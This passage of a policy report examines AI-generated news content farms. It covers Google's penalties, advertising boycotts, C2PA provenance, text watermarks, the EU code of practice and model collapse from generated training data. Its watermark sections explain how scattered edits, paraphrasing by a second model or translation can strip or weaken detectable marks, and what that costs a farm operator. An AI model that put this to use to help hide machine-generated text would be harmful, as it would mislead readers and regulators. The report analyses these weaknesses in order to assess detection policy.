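| Expired domain abuse | Buying a lapsed domain and using its old standing to promote poor pages | March 2024 |
| Site reputation abuse | Putting another company's pages on a trusted site to exploit its standing | May 2024 |

When a human reviewer at Google finds a violation, the company can take a "manual action" that lowers the pages in search results or removes them. The owner receives a notice and can ask for a review after fixing the problem. Google also makes automatic changes that affect many sites at once, without notifying each owner.

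Ian Nuttall, a web entrepreneur who was tracking 49,345 sites, found that 837 of them had vanished from Google within days of the March 2024 penalties. He estimated that they had been getting 20.7 million visits a month from Google, an average of about 25,000 each. Originality.ai, a company that sells an AI detector, reported signs of generated text on every removed site it checked, and classified at least 90% of the posts on half of them as AI-generated.

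These counts are good evidence that Google removed content farms, but weak evidence about how many it missed. The 837 sites were 1.7% of a list that Nuttall had compiled for other reasons. Originality.ai did not run its test on the sites that survived. If most of them also had machine-written posts, generated text would explain little about which sites Google chose to remove. Neither count shows whether the owners started again, as BNN Breaking's did with TrimFeed.

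Google anticipated such moves in its rule on rented reputation. Under its *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024), an owner who moves penalised pages to another section of the same site can face wider penalties, and moving them to another trusted site may break the rule again. Moving them to a new domain with no reputation is much safer, because the pages then have to earn their own search ranking. The new domain's country makes no difference.

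The rule on expired domains has worked less well. Libération (May 2025) described how search specialists in France still bought abandoned domains and filled them with generated text to get into Google Discover. One site, franchementbien.fr, published stories about the large retailers Darty, Leroy Merlin and Carrefour, and all three companies denied them.

That November, a site called "mountainbrooksolarproject" reached the top of Google Discover in Britain with a false story that people over 60 would get a free television licence. Waugh (2025) reported in *Google promises Discover 'fix' as more fake AI stories top rankings* that the story was visible to 2.95 million people. The site's name seems unrelated to the story, and Search Engine Land's *Google Discover fixing fake AI spam problem* mentions a theory that the spammers were using expired domains that Google had once trusted. Google said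 it was working on a fix.

In France, the audience for generated news sites grew by 5% between April 2025 and April 2026, a period that includes this promise. The audience might have grown faster without the fix, so the figure can't show whether it worked, but the sites were far from gone. At an event in Paris in July 2026, Google presented advice for site owners and measures to filter generated junk out of Discover, according to Journal du Net's *Search Central Live Paris* (2026).

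### A different rule for European searchers

Since 30 August 2026, Google has applied its rule against abusing a site's reputation differently in the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. The dispute over the rule began with newspapers. Many of them publish discount codes, product reviews or sponsored articles that another company produces, and Google treats some of these sections as an abuse of the newspaper's reputation.

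Google began enforcing its site reputation abuse policy in Europe in January 2025, about eight months after it had started in America. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To Europe* (2025) quotes a search specialist who saw nearly all the targeted sections disappear from Italian results, except those of the news agency Ansa. Similar sections disappeared from German results a few days later. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To German Sites* reports that some sites in one day's screenshot of a search for Adidas discount codes were missing from the next day's. Specialists choose striking examples, so these reports show how abruptly a penalty takes effect but not how many sites it hit.

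The European Publishers Council complained that the rule fell mainly on news publishers, who routinely earn money from advertising and affiliate partnerships (The Next Web, 2026). On 13 November 2025 the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Markets Act, the EU law on the largest online platforms (eucrim, *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments*). The law requires Google to give businesses fair and non-discriminatory access to its search engine. *Breaking Down the EU's Investigation into Google's Search Policy* (Tech Policy Press) explains that this requirement covers rankings. The fine for a breach can reach 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or about $40 billion for Google's parent company.

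Google called the investigation misguided. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*, a spokesperson said the company wanted to protect users from "deceptive practices like 'parasite SEO' spam". Parasite SEO is the industry's term for rented reputation. Google nevertheless changed its approach, hoping to settle the case. Its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) warned that too broad a reading of the Act could stop it from dealing with real threats to its search results. The Commission could still fine Google until it formally closes the case.

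A manual action under this rule now changes only the results that people outside the EEA see. Inside the EEA, Google may instead treat the rented section as a separate site, so that over time it ranks on its own merits. Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, points out that the two treatments may have much the same effect, since a discount-code section may not rank well without the newspaper's standing. But the EEA treatment is slower, and Google has not said how long it takes. Publishers who lose a request for review can also go to mediation.

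Google thus applies one of its rules more leniently to searches made from the EEA, wherever the publisher is based. A publisher in Berlin still gets the harsher treatment when somebody searches from Ohio. Operators therefore can't gain by moving their company or server, but they could gain by targeting European readers, and content farms already choose which readers to target.

Because of this split, sections that Google had penalised before 30 August should have risen in European results afterwards but not in American ones. The content, owner and host are the same in both, so the difference between the two changes would measure how much the penalty had lowered the sections' rankings. Companies that track search rankings by country already have the data.

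The change does not cover Google's other spam rules, and Google used one of them on the night of 3 November, when it dropped the nine large French sites from Discover. According to Le Fil IA, Google cited mass production of content and cloaking, which means showing a search engine something different from what readers see, in an e-mail to one of the publishers. Four of the nine sites were on newspapers' own domains, the arrangement the rule on rented reputation targets, but Google apparently didn't need that rule to remove them.

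### Discover and sites from the reader's own country

In February 2026 Google changed Discover to show people more "locally relevant content from websites based in their country". Google released the update first to English-language users in the United States and said it would expand it to all countries and languages in the following months (Google, 2026). The update was also meant to reduce clickbait and favour sites with expertise in a subject.

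Google did not explain how it decides where a website is based. If it uses the same signals as in search, the Bulletin's owner can imitate most of them. The preference would then reward a foreign operator for hiding his location better.

It could also give the operator a reason to move to the readers' country. In the earlier calculation of whether a move pays, losing search traffic cost him the same wherever he was. Suppose that readers from Discover are worth €50,000 a year to him and that Discover shows foreign sites 10% less often. Staying abroad would then cost him €5,000 a year, as much as the assumed price of a move. If he moved, he would be accepting stricter law in exchange for readers, the reverse of regulatory arbitrage.

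No published figures show whether foreign content farms lost American readers after February. The network run from Cambodia was still registering domains for its fake American newsrooms in October, but it also draws readers from Facebook, so its growth is poor evidence about Discover.

In early October 2026 Google added three requirements to its rules for what Discover and similar services may show. Le Fil IA, summarising an article by Next, reports that Google now penalises invented author profiles, asks publishers to check the accuracy of generated text by hand before publishing it, and favours human work over automatically produced pages. The second requirement closely resembles the condition under which the EU's AI Act lets a publisher omit a label. Google can apply it to an operator in Cambodia on its own, but the operator risks nothing worse than losing his readers.

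A month later, Google removed the nine French sites from Discover. According to Next, this happened at night in France because Google's staff in the United States decide such penalties. The monitoring service 1492.vision estimated that the nine sites had supplied about 2% of the articles Discover showed in France. Eight of them had regularly appeared in the service's list of the ten most prominent AI-generated news sites. If newspapers filled every place the sites left, their share of Discover would rise by about two percentage points, which is small beside the 22% fall in French publishers' visits over the previous year.

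### Cutting off the advertising

Advertisers usually don't choose the sites where their advertisements appear, because software auctions the space among many buyers in the fraction of a second after a reader opens a page. NewsGuard reports that 141 well-known brands advertised on AI content farms in one two-month period. Buyers who subscribe to its list of these sites can tell the software not to bid for space on them.

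NewsGuard has published no figures for how much money its list has cost the farms or how many have closed because of it. The number of farms it has found has kept growing, but that is weak evidence about whether the list works, because NewsGuard has also been improving its search.

When some advertisers leave an ad auction, the others can still bid, usually at lower prices. Suppose a content farm's income falls from $2 to 50 cents per thousand views. An article that cost $30 to write now needs 60,000 views to pay for itself instead of 15,000, which would ruin most publishers who pay writers. A generated page that cost one cent needs 20 views instead of five. So an advertising boycott that would have closed a content farm with paid writers may leave a machine-written one in business, unless the boycott cuts income almost to nothing.

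Han and colleagues, who found so many misinformation and hate sites using Cloudflare, also studied what happened when companies stopped serving such sites. Sites that lost a host, a registrar or protection against attacks nearly always came back through another provider. Those that lost mainstream ways of making money seemed to struggle to stay online, though Han and colleagues call this finding anecdotal. It is plausible because thousands of hosts will store a website for a few euros, while only a few advertising networks pay well to reach its readers.

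Google has the most direct power here because it runs AdSense. After the 2016 American election, when young people in Veles, Macedonia, had earned money from invented political stories, Google reviewed 550 sites it suspected of misleading readers about who they were. It took action against 340 of them and permanently expelled nearly 200 publishers. Google published those numbers but not what happened to the publishers afterwards. A useful follow-up would record whether the same people opened accounts under other names or moved to ad networks that paid less.

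Such a study would also have to separate lost advertising from other pressures. For example, Brown Brothers Media stopped publishing within two weeks of a press exposé, but the articles had also damaged its reputation with readers and partners. Cutting off advertising does nothing to sites that don't depend on it, such as the pro-Russian fake newspapers or the 32 sites that exist to carry paid links.

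### Age checks and the readers who went elsewhere

Nobody has yet measured how a labelling law affects AI-generated news sites. The closest measured case is age verification for pornography sites. Louisiana began requiring these sites to verify their visitors' ages in January 2023, and by January 2026 such laws were active in 25 American states, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the Texas version by six votes to three. The comparison is useful because, as with labelling rules, some foreign sites obey these laws and others ignore them.

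In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, David Lang and colleagues (2025) used Google's public data on how often people in each state search for a term. They tracked searches for Pornhub, the largest site that complied; XVideos, the largest that did not; VPN services; and pornography in general. In most states with these laws, Pornhub complied by blocking all local visitors.

For each state with a law, the researchers built a synthetic control, a weighted average of states without one, choosing the weights so that the average matched the state's searches before the law. Any gap between the two afterwards is the estimated effect. A simple before-and-after comparison would have mixed up the law's effect with everything else that changed in the same months. The researchers registered the design in advance and repeated the analysis with many different choices to check that no single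 choice had produced the result.

Three months after the laws took effect, searches for Pornhub were 51% lower than in the controls. Searches for XVideos were 48.1% higher and searches for VPNs 23.6% higher. Lang and colleagues think the laws probably reduced overall interest somewhat, but people mainly adapted by going to sites that did not check their age.

How much of Pornhub's lost demand moved to XVideos depends on how popular each site was before the laws. In a hypothetical state with 100 searches for Pornhub and 50 for XVideos, the laws would leave 49 and 74, an 18% fall in the total. If both sites started at 100, they would end at 49 and 148, and the total would barely change, from 200 to 197.

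Search volume is also an imperfect measure of visits. People can visit a bookmarked site without searching for it, and those who find Pornhub closed may stop searching for it by name. A Texan who searches for Pornhub through a VPN server in California may be counted as a Californian, which would exaggerate the fall in Texas and inflate the count in the comparison state.

When ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy in the spring of 2023, after the data protection authority acted against it, Italians searched more for VPNs. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compared Italy with a synthetic control and estimated that the VPN share of searches was 52.2 percentage points higher on the first working day and 20.6 points higher on average over that week. The effect faded over the next three days, probably because people had found a way to reach ChatGPT. These figures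 come from an index of search interest, so they don't mean that half of all Italian searches were about VPNs.

In both cases readers changed sites without the publisher relocating. The Czech company that owns XVideos avoided the Texas law by ignoring it, and gained visitors from a competitor that did not. The same could happen under the EU's labelling duty. If labels put readers off, honest sites that add them will lose readers, some of them to unlabelled sites whose owners the authorities can't reach.

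However, people searched for pornography and ChatGPT because they wanted them and knew their names, while hardly anyone wants the Lakeside Bulletin in particular. A reader who no longer sees it in Discover will not install a VPN to get it back, so far fewer readers should evade a block or a delisting than evade an age check. But Discover may replace the Bulletin with another content farm.

Governments that try to stop readers from evading rules can cause other damage. Some lawmakers have discussed banning VPNs, though companies routinely use them to connect their employees, as *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) points out. Rules on generated news need such measures much less.

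The American study's method should carry over well to the German-speaking countries. German-speaking Switzerland is outside the EU but shares a language with Germany and Austria, where the labelling duty has applied since August. A researcher could track visits to labelled and unlabelled German-language content farms in all three countries, using the months before August to build the comparison. The Swiss figures would be an imperfect control because some Swiss readers would also see the labels on German sites, which would make the law's effect look smaller than it is.

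## Tests of labels, watermarks and signed provenance

A comparison of labelled and unlabelled content farms is only as reliable as the labels, and a visible label depends on the publisher's honesty. The software that generates the content can also mark it before the publisher sees it, by attaching a signed record to the file or hiding a pattern in the content itself.

### Signed metadata

Most companies that attach signed records follow the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which sets technical rules for recording where content came from. For example, a designer might make a picture with an image generator that follows C2PA and post it on LinkedIn.

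1. The generator writes a list of statements about the picture, such as the name of the software, the time, and the fact that a model made it.
2. It calculates a hash of the picture, a short string of characters that comes out differently if anyone changes the file. The statements and the hash go into a record called the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with its maker's secret key and attaches a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches for the maker's name.
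4. LinkedIn recalculates the hash, checks the signature against the public key in the certificate, and looks for the authority on a list of those it trusts.
5. If everything matches, LinkedIn shows a badge. A reader who selects it can see the software or camera, the creation date and the organisation that issued the credentials, according to CJID's *Can We Trust AI Labels?*, by a West African journalism organisation.

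If someone alters a picture after it is signed, the hash no longer matches and the check fails. If a stranger signs it with a home-made certificate, the signature is valid but the issuer is not on the list of trusted authorities. Deleting the manifest leaves an ordinary picture with nothing to check, so no check fails. A valid signature also doesn't show that the content is accurate, since a camera can sign a photograph of a forged document.

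Plain text is the hardest case for signed provenance. A PDF can carry a manifest, but a language model's service sends the owner of the Lakeside Bulletin only a string of characters, which he pastes into his website. He could publish a signed manifest beside the article, but he has no reason to, and a reader who copied part of the text would not copy the manifest with it.

### A pattern in the choice of words

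A mark that survives copying has to be in the words. A language model writes one token at a time, choosing from a list of likely next tokens, and a text watermark slightly changes how it chooses. In *Watermarking*, Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) study a simplified version of SynthID, Google's watermark. The software combines a secret key with the four preceding tokens to give every possible next token a score of 0 or 1. The scores look like coin tosses, but anyone with the key can reproduce them. The software then draws two candidates from the model's list and, if only one scores 1, keeps it.

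In text without the watermark, about half the tokens score 1. If the two candidates always differed, three-quarters of the tokens in marked text would score 1, because both candidates score 0 only a quarter of the time. When the software draws the same token twice, it has no choice to make and the chance stays at a half. If *C* is the probability of drawing the same token twice, the expected share of 1s is

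1/2 + (1 − *C*)/4.

In one kind of text that Delbianco and colleagues simulated, about 59.5% of the tokens in marked passages scored 1. A marked passage of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, would then contain about 119 such tokens. An unmarked passage of that length would average 100, and its count would typically vary by about seven. At 1,600 tokens, the counts would be about 952 and 800, with a typical variation of only about 20, so the longer marked passage is much easier to identify.

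A model reporting a football result has almost no choice of words, so *C* is close to 1 and the watermark pattern nearly disappears. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) calls factual answers and computer code "fundamentally unwatermarkable" for this reason. The Bulletin's health advice could carry a watermark much better than its match reports.

### What editing does to the pattern

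Each score depends on a token and the four before it, so replacing one token spoils up to five scores. If an editor replaces a share *d* of the tokens at random, the share of scores that keep the pattern is (1 − *d*)⁵. Replacing one token in ten leaves 59% of the scores intact. The detector has no way to separate these from the spoiled scores, so it must test for a weaker pattern across the whole text. The edited passage must be nearly three times as long as an unedited one to give equally strong evidence.

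Delbianco and colleagues simulated a watermark detector that can return "inconclusive" as a result. With one token in ten replaced, it confirmed the watermark in 23.9% of marked passages of about 200 tokens and was inconclusive on about two-thirds. At 3,200 tokens it confirmed 89.9%. These percentages probably don't apply to Google's SynthID, because the simulation used artificial word choices and one round of selection, while SynthID uses several. Longer texts should still make SynthID's watermark easier to confirm.

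The researchers also set the detector's thresholds on unedited text and then tested it on passages with 15% of the tokens replaced. It wrongly ruled out the watermark in at least 80% of the marked passages. If a company tested its detector only on its model's raw output, the detector could also wrongly rule out watermarks in articles from the web.

Paraphrasing damages watermarks more than scattered edits do because it changes most of the words and their order. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), researchers watermarked text from two open models and had a small third model rewrite it. Their detector still recognised 34.9% of the texts from one model and 57.0% of those from the other. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), paraphrasing removed the SynthID watermark from 58 of the 59 texts where the detector had found it. But that study used a version of SynthID from an open research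 toolkit, which found the watermark in only about 20% of texts before paraphrasing, so its result is a poor guide to Google's own system. An independent test cited in the same study found that SynthID's detection rate was 49.8% after a paraphrase and 23.2% after translation.

Newer watermarks are easier to detect after a text has been altered. *PASA* (2026) ties the random scores to the meaning of the text instead of the exact words. When both detectors wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked texts, it detected 93% of marked texts that software had altered, compared with 73.5% for a standard word-based watermark. It also held up better against paraphrasing.

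A drawback of watermarks that survive heavy editing is that someone could insert a false accusation into a marked article and make the model's supplier appear responsible for it.

The Bulletin's owner could remove a word-based watermark cheaply. If a second model rewrote each article for another cent, a page would need ten views to pay for itself instead of five, at the advertising rate assumed earlier.

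### Whether platforms keep and show the marks

Metadata helps readers only if sites read and display it. In October 2025 Indicator, a publication about online deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool.

Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded 17 files from ten tools to four platforms on 21 September, seven weeks after the EU's marking duty began. YouTube accepted only the eight videos among them.

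| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 | Labelled in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |

The two tests used different tools, and the September samples are small. Even so, Instagram's rise from one in seven to more than four in five is too large to be due to chance.

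Platforms miss some files because they look for different kinds of record. Meta AI uses a metadata field defined by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. In March, Instagram recognised some of these images, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Platforms also remove metadata. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts and found most of the original metadata gone, although Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still find their own marks. This is a good reason to watermark a picture as well as attach a signed record to it.

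Platforms label AI-generated content less often in real posts than in test uploads. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 public posts, mostly on subjects such as war and elections, and reviewed 500 by hand. The deepfakes they identified on those subjects had a median of 160,000 views, and platforms had labelled only 33% of them. Most test files still had their marks when uploaded, while a real post may be a screenshot, an edited copy or the output of a tool that adds no mark.

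All these audits tested pictures and video. According to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), nine of the platforms it examined look for marks attached to the file, which a pasted article does not have. Medium, a site for written articles, uses detection software and has a person review anything the software flags.

Readers can sometimes check a file themselves with a public detector. In August, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for such detectors from thirteen large AI companies. Seven companies did not appear to have one. Among the other six, only one company's detector recognised every image made with that company's own tool.

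### The EU code of practice

The AI Act requires machine-readable marks "as far as technically feasible", and a voluntary code sets out specific measures for companies. Independent experts drafted the code, which the European Commission published on 10 June 2026 and judged adequate on 8 July. Companies that sign can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show that their own methods are adequate.

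The code's section for suppliers of AI systems asks them to put both a signed record and an imperceptible watermark on pictures, sound and video. IPTC notes that C2PA is the only technology that fits the code's description of the record, though the code doesn't name it. Plain text needs only a watermark, because it can't hold metadata. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that this requirement applies only to passages longer than 200 tokens. Delbianco and colleagues' simulation suggests that the shortest marked texts will often be too short to identify after light editing.

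Signatories must also keep existing metadata when their systems transform a marked file, and forbid users to remove it. They must offer a detector, normally free. For plain text, they may restrict access to the detector while its results remain unreliable, provided that verified experts with a legitimate need can still use it. So a fact-checker could test an article from the Bulletin, but an ordinary reader might not be able to.

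By 2 February 2027 signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared service. Until then, a fact-checker may have to try each company's detector separately. If twenty detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human writing, and their mistakes are independent, at least one will flag a human-written article 18% of the time.

Publishers can sign a separate section on visible labels. For articles, the label goes above or near the headline or in the colophon (the block of publication details), according to PPC Land (2026). A publisher that relies on human review must document its process but needn't record each review, so an inspector will find it hard to prove that nobody checked a particular article.

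By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 signed the suppliers' section and 219 signed the publishers' section, so 56 signed both. The suppliers' list includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not the Chinese language model developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. The publishers' list includes several Greek and Lithuanian news sites, but none of the companies behind the nine French sites that Google dropped from Discover.

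### Marks that travel and duties that do not

The model's supplier adds a text watermark before the Bulletin's owner receives the text, so a duty on the supplier covers that text wherever he hosts the site. A publisher's duty to label the text doesn't have the same reach, because the owner has to add the visible label himself.

This works only if the supplier marks text for all its customers. If it marked text only for European accounts, the owner would have a new reason to place his business, or at least his billing address, outside Europe. A supplier has some incentive to mark everything, because the Act also covers output used in the EU and the supplier can't know where a customer will publish an article.

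Openly released models are the larger gap. Companies usually add text watermarks in the software that picks each token rather than in the model itself, so someone who downloads the model and runs it can leave that step out. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025) reported that the code's first draft suggested building the mark into the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. WITNESS's *Input to the Second Draft of the First Code of Practice* (2026) urged the drafters to keep a measure of this kind, but the final code softened it. Mistral, which releases open models, signed the code, but its signature doesn't bind people who download them.

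An operator who builds his own system from a downloaded model may count as its supplier under the Act, and would then owe both the mark and the label. Both duties would fall on the person European authorities would find hardest to reach. Since he could build the system without moving abroad, the arbitrage would lie in his choice of software rather than country. Pathak proposes watermarks that follow an international standard as one way to bridge different legal systems, but a standard can't force anyone to turn the watermark on.

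Detectors may cover part of this gap, and marks may cover some of the detectors' failures. The newest American models that He and Govindan's system missed come from companies that have signed the code. The Chinese models that it mostly caught come from MiniMax, Zhipu and DeepSeek, which have not signed. The exception is Kimi K3, which the system missed and whose maker, Moonshot, has not signed.

Translation may be another way round the rules. Stephenson Harwood, a law firm, lists AI-generated translations among the outputs that need no mark. An operator could have one model write an article and a second tool translate it. The translation might then carry no mark from the second tool and too little of the first model's mark to detect.

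### What a missing mark implies

Suppose that a share *p* of pages are generated, that a checker can find a mark on a share *c* of those, and that human-written pages never carry one. Out of all pages, *p*(1 − *c*) are generated and unmarked, and 1 − *p* are human and unmarked. The chance that an unmarked page is generated is therefore

*p*(1 − *c*) / (*p*(1 − *c*) + 1 − *p*).

The table uses the estimate that 24% of web pages contain generated text, and Graphite's finding that about half of new English articles do.

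| Pages | No marks | Marks on 50% of generated pages | Marks on 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pages, 24% generated | 24% | 13.6% | 3.1% |
| New English articles, 50% generated | 50% | 33.3% | 9.1% |

The column without marks is the closest guide for text already on the web. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) confirms that content published before 2 August 2026 needs no mark. The rate *c* combines how often the writer used a model that marks its text with how often the mark survived. If 70% of generated pages came from such models and 60% of the marks survived, *c* would be 42% and an unmarked page would still have a 15.5% chance of being generated.

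Even a high average marking rate can mislead, because people who want to hide that their pages are AI-generated avoid marking them. In an invented sample of 1,000 pages, people wrote 760, ordinary businesses generated 200 and content farms generated 40. If 190 of the business pages and four of the farm pages carry marks, 81% of the generated pages are marked. Of the 806 unmarked pages, 46 (5.7%) are generated, and 36 of those come from farms. An unmarked page therefore has a 4.5% chance of coming from a farm, slightly more than the 4% chance for a page picked at random from the whole sample.

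Readers may trust a post more because it has no label. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research in which labelling some posts increased belief in misleading posts that had no label. They also cite studies in which labelled posts attracted less engagement, which gives publishers a reason to leave labels off. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) concludes that a missing label is not enough evidence that nobody used AI.

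Finding a mark is more useful than finding none, at least to a regulator. If a detector found a watermark in an unlabelled Bulletin article about a town council, the regulator could ask the owner to show that a person had reviewed the article.

### Proving who published

Marking schemes work badly against operators with a reason to hide, so another approach lets honest publishers prove who they are. IPTC keeps a list of certificates belonging to news publishers whose identity it has checked. The BBC and the Canadian broadcaster CBC were among the first on the list. When a listed publisher signs a video with C2PA, a checker that uses the list can confirm which organisation signed it.

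A signature adds little to an article on the publisher's own site, because the browser already checks that the page comes from the domain in the address bar. Neither the signature nor the browser's check shows whether the owner runs a proper newsroom. *Silicon Canals* would have passed the browser's check both before and after Brown Brothers Media bought it.

Under the Journalism Trust Initiative, which Reporters Without Borders started, an outlet answers questions about its owners, income, editorial rules, corrections and use of automated tools. It publishes the answers and can then pay an independent auditor to check them.

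This approach depends little on where the operator lives. European authorities may be unable to make the people in Siem Reap label their articles, but whoever keeps the list can leave them off until they prove who they are. A serious check should also have stopped the London Post, whose director nobody could find. Reworld Media would probably pass an identity check, even though it owns three of the French sites that Google dropped for mass-producing content. Courts and regulators can use verification to learn whom to contact, but it doesn't show that a person wrote the articles.

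A missing verification is also hard to interpret. Suppose that one news site in ten is a content farm and that no farm passes the check. If 5% of honest sites have signed up, an unverified site has a 10.5% chance of being a farm, barely above the original 10%. If 80% have signed up, the chance rises to 36%, but a search engine that demoted every unverified site would still be demoting honest sites nearly two-thirds of the time.

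Those people would probably be small outlets and outlets in poor countries. A €3,000 audit (an invented price) would cost a village news site that earns €30,000 a year a tenth of its income, but a newspaper that earns €30 million only 0.01%. Naming an owner can be dangerous where governments jail journalists. Private lists have a similar effect. EU DisinfoLab's *AI Disinfo Hub* describes a NewsGuard chatbot that answers only from the roughly 12,000 outlets NewsGuard's analysts have rated reliable, so an honest site they have never examined cannot appear in its answers.

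Supporters can reply that the questionnaire takes time but little money, that foundations could pay for audits, and that a list could keep an endangered owner's name confidential, a form of Froomkin's traceable anonymity. They can add that search engines already favour established names, as the generated articles on French newspapers' domains show. These replies address the complaint about cost better than the complaint about exclusion. If search engines and advertisers relied on the list, outlets missing from it would lose readers and income, whatever the reason for their absence.

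A search engine could limit the harm by using verification only to choose between near-identical versions of a story. An unverified local paper's own reporting would then be unaffected unless a verified outlet copied it.

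## Experiments on generated text in training data

Companies that train language models also have to decide which sites to trust, across billions of pages that nobody will read. If the Lakeside Bulletin gets into a training set, its false stories and style can affect a model that people use everywhere, including in countries that block the site.

### From a web page to a training batch

Training sets usually start with a web crawl. Common Crawl releases average 2.74 billion page captures each, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) reports that more than 80% of the tokens OpenAI collected for GPT-3, its 2020 model, came from that archive. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't connect through French internet providers or consult Google's index, so a site that those providers block or Google delists can still enter the archive.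 A permissive host country helps the operator only by making the site more likely to be online at the next crawl.

Software then extracts the main text from each page and drops the menus and advertisements. *ReScraper* (2026) began with 18 million English pages from Common Crawl, totaling 17.69 billion tokens. After a small language model cleaned them, 7.44 billion unique tokens remained, or 42%.

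The next step removes duplicates. A common method cuts each page into short overlapping phrases, turns them into hashes and treats two pages as copies if they share most of their hashes. This catches a farm that copies articles word for word but misses one that rewrites them. If 300 farms paraphrase the same newspaper story, the training set may hold 300 pages with one page's worth of information. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) derived formulas for how far a model falls short of its predicted improvement when a corpus repeats meanings.

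The next step is quality scoring, which in its simplest form is a set of rules. He and Govindan used the rules from Dolma, an open training corpus, when they counted generated sites. The rules drop lines that don't end in punctuation and reject pages with heavy repetition, few common words or too many bullet points. Of 50.3 million Common Crawl pages, 32% had at least 200 tokens of English, 27.1% also passed Dolma's rules, and 20.7% were also mostly free of text found elsewhere on the same site. A typical chatbot article would easily pass Dolma's rules because it has full sentences and tidy punctuation.

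*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that a page of computer-generated gibberish got into FineWeb, a public training corpus made from Common Crawl. The filters removed nearly all similar pages, but the language check rated this one as English with high confidence. The paper concludes that developers need to check whether text is correct or where it came from, because surface quality is a poor guide to either.

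The last step is mixing, which determines how often a model trains on each kind of text. OpenAI drew 60% of GPT-3's training batches from Common Crawl, less than its share of the collected tokens, and 3% from Wikipedia, several times its share. GPT-3 therefore trained on each Wikipedia article about three times but on less than half of the crawled text. A false claim on Wikipedia gets more weight in training than the same claim on a content farm.

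None of these steps looks up where a site's server or owner is. Country affects the result only if an engineer adds a rule about it, or indirectly through language.

Honest publishers can also withdraw their pages from training data. The *New York Times* blocks both OpenAI's crawler and Common Crawl's. By 2024, owners had closed more than 28% of the most actively maintained sources in C4, another corpus made from Common Crawl, to crawlers. Content farms have little reason to do the same, since a chatbot that cites them may send them readers. If 24 of every 100 pages are generated and owners withdraw 28% of the human-written pages, about 55 human-written pages remain, and the generated share rises from 24% to about 30% without any new generated pages.

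### Models that learn from their own output

*RAG Collapse* (2026) uses a die to illustrate what can go wrong when a model trains on text that an earlier model wrote. Someone rolls a fair die ten times and then reweights it so that each number comes up as often as it did in those rolls. If no 2 came up, the new die will never roll a 2. The chance that at least one number is missing from the first ten rolls is 73%, and after enough rounds of rolling and reweighting, only one number is left. In a language model, rare words, obscure facts and unusual styles are the most likely to disappear.

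Shumailov, Gal and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They took a language model with 125 million parameters (the numbers it learns), trained it further on Wikipedia articles and had it write a new data set. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on that output and repeated the process for nine generations. Given a prompt about medieval church architecture, the last model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. They also found the same loss of rare material in two other kinds of generative model.

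The experiment was harsher than training on web text in one respect, because each model trained almost entirely on its predecessor's output. When the researchers kept 10% of the original articles in every round, the models got only slightly worse. New text on the web is also added to old text instead of replacing it.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) trained small models, of roughly 10 to 130 million parameters, on simple children's stories, then used the models' output to train later generations. The models deteriorated when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but their performance stayed about level when it was added to everything collected so far, including the original stories.

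The reason is visible in a model that learns only one number, such as the average length of a sentence. Each batch of text that the model writes has an average slightly different from the model's own, by a random error with variance *s*². If every batch replaces the last, the errors add up, and after *n* generations the variance is *ns*². If the batches accumulate, the *n*th batch is only 1/*n* of the pool, so its error moves the estimate by only 1/*n* as much. The variance is then

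*s*²(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²),

which never exceeds about 1.64*s*². After 100 generations the variance is 100*s*² with replacement and 1.63*s*² with accumulation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a bound of this form for linear regression.

Accumulation requires more training with each generation because the pool keeps growing. By the hundredth generation, the original text makes up 1% of the pool. Kazdan and others later tried a compromise, training every generation on a fixed-size sample from the growing pool. The models did worse than with full accumulation, but the damage seemed to level off. Models trained on the real web should degrade less than in either experiment, since people keep writing. Caswell (2026), in *The internet is full of AI slop*, reported on a study in which even tiny amounts of human data could prevent collapse.

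Other theorists are more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026), which surveys the field, cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data in a training set can stop a model from improving as the set grows. New models have kept improving even though the generated share of the web is far higher, which suggests that the result doesn't apply directly to the web.

The same one-number model helps to reconcile the two findings. Let *p* be the generated share of the data and *b* the gap between the generated and human averages. With *n* examples, the expected squared error is

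*s*²/*n* + *p*²*b*².

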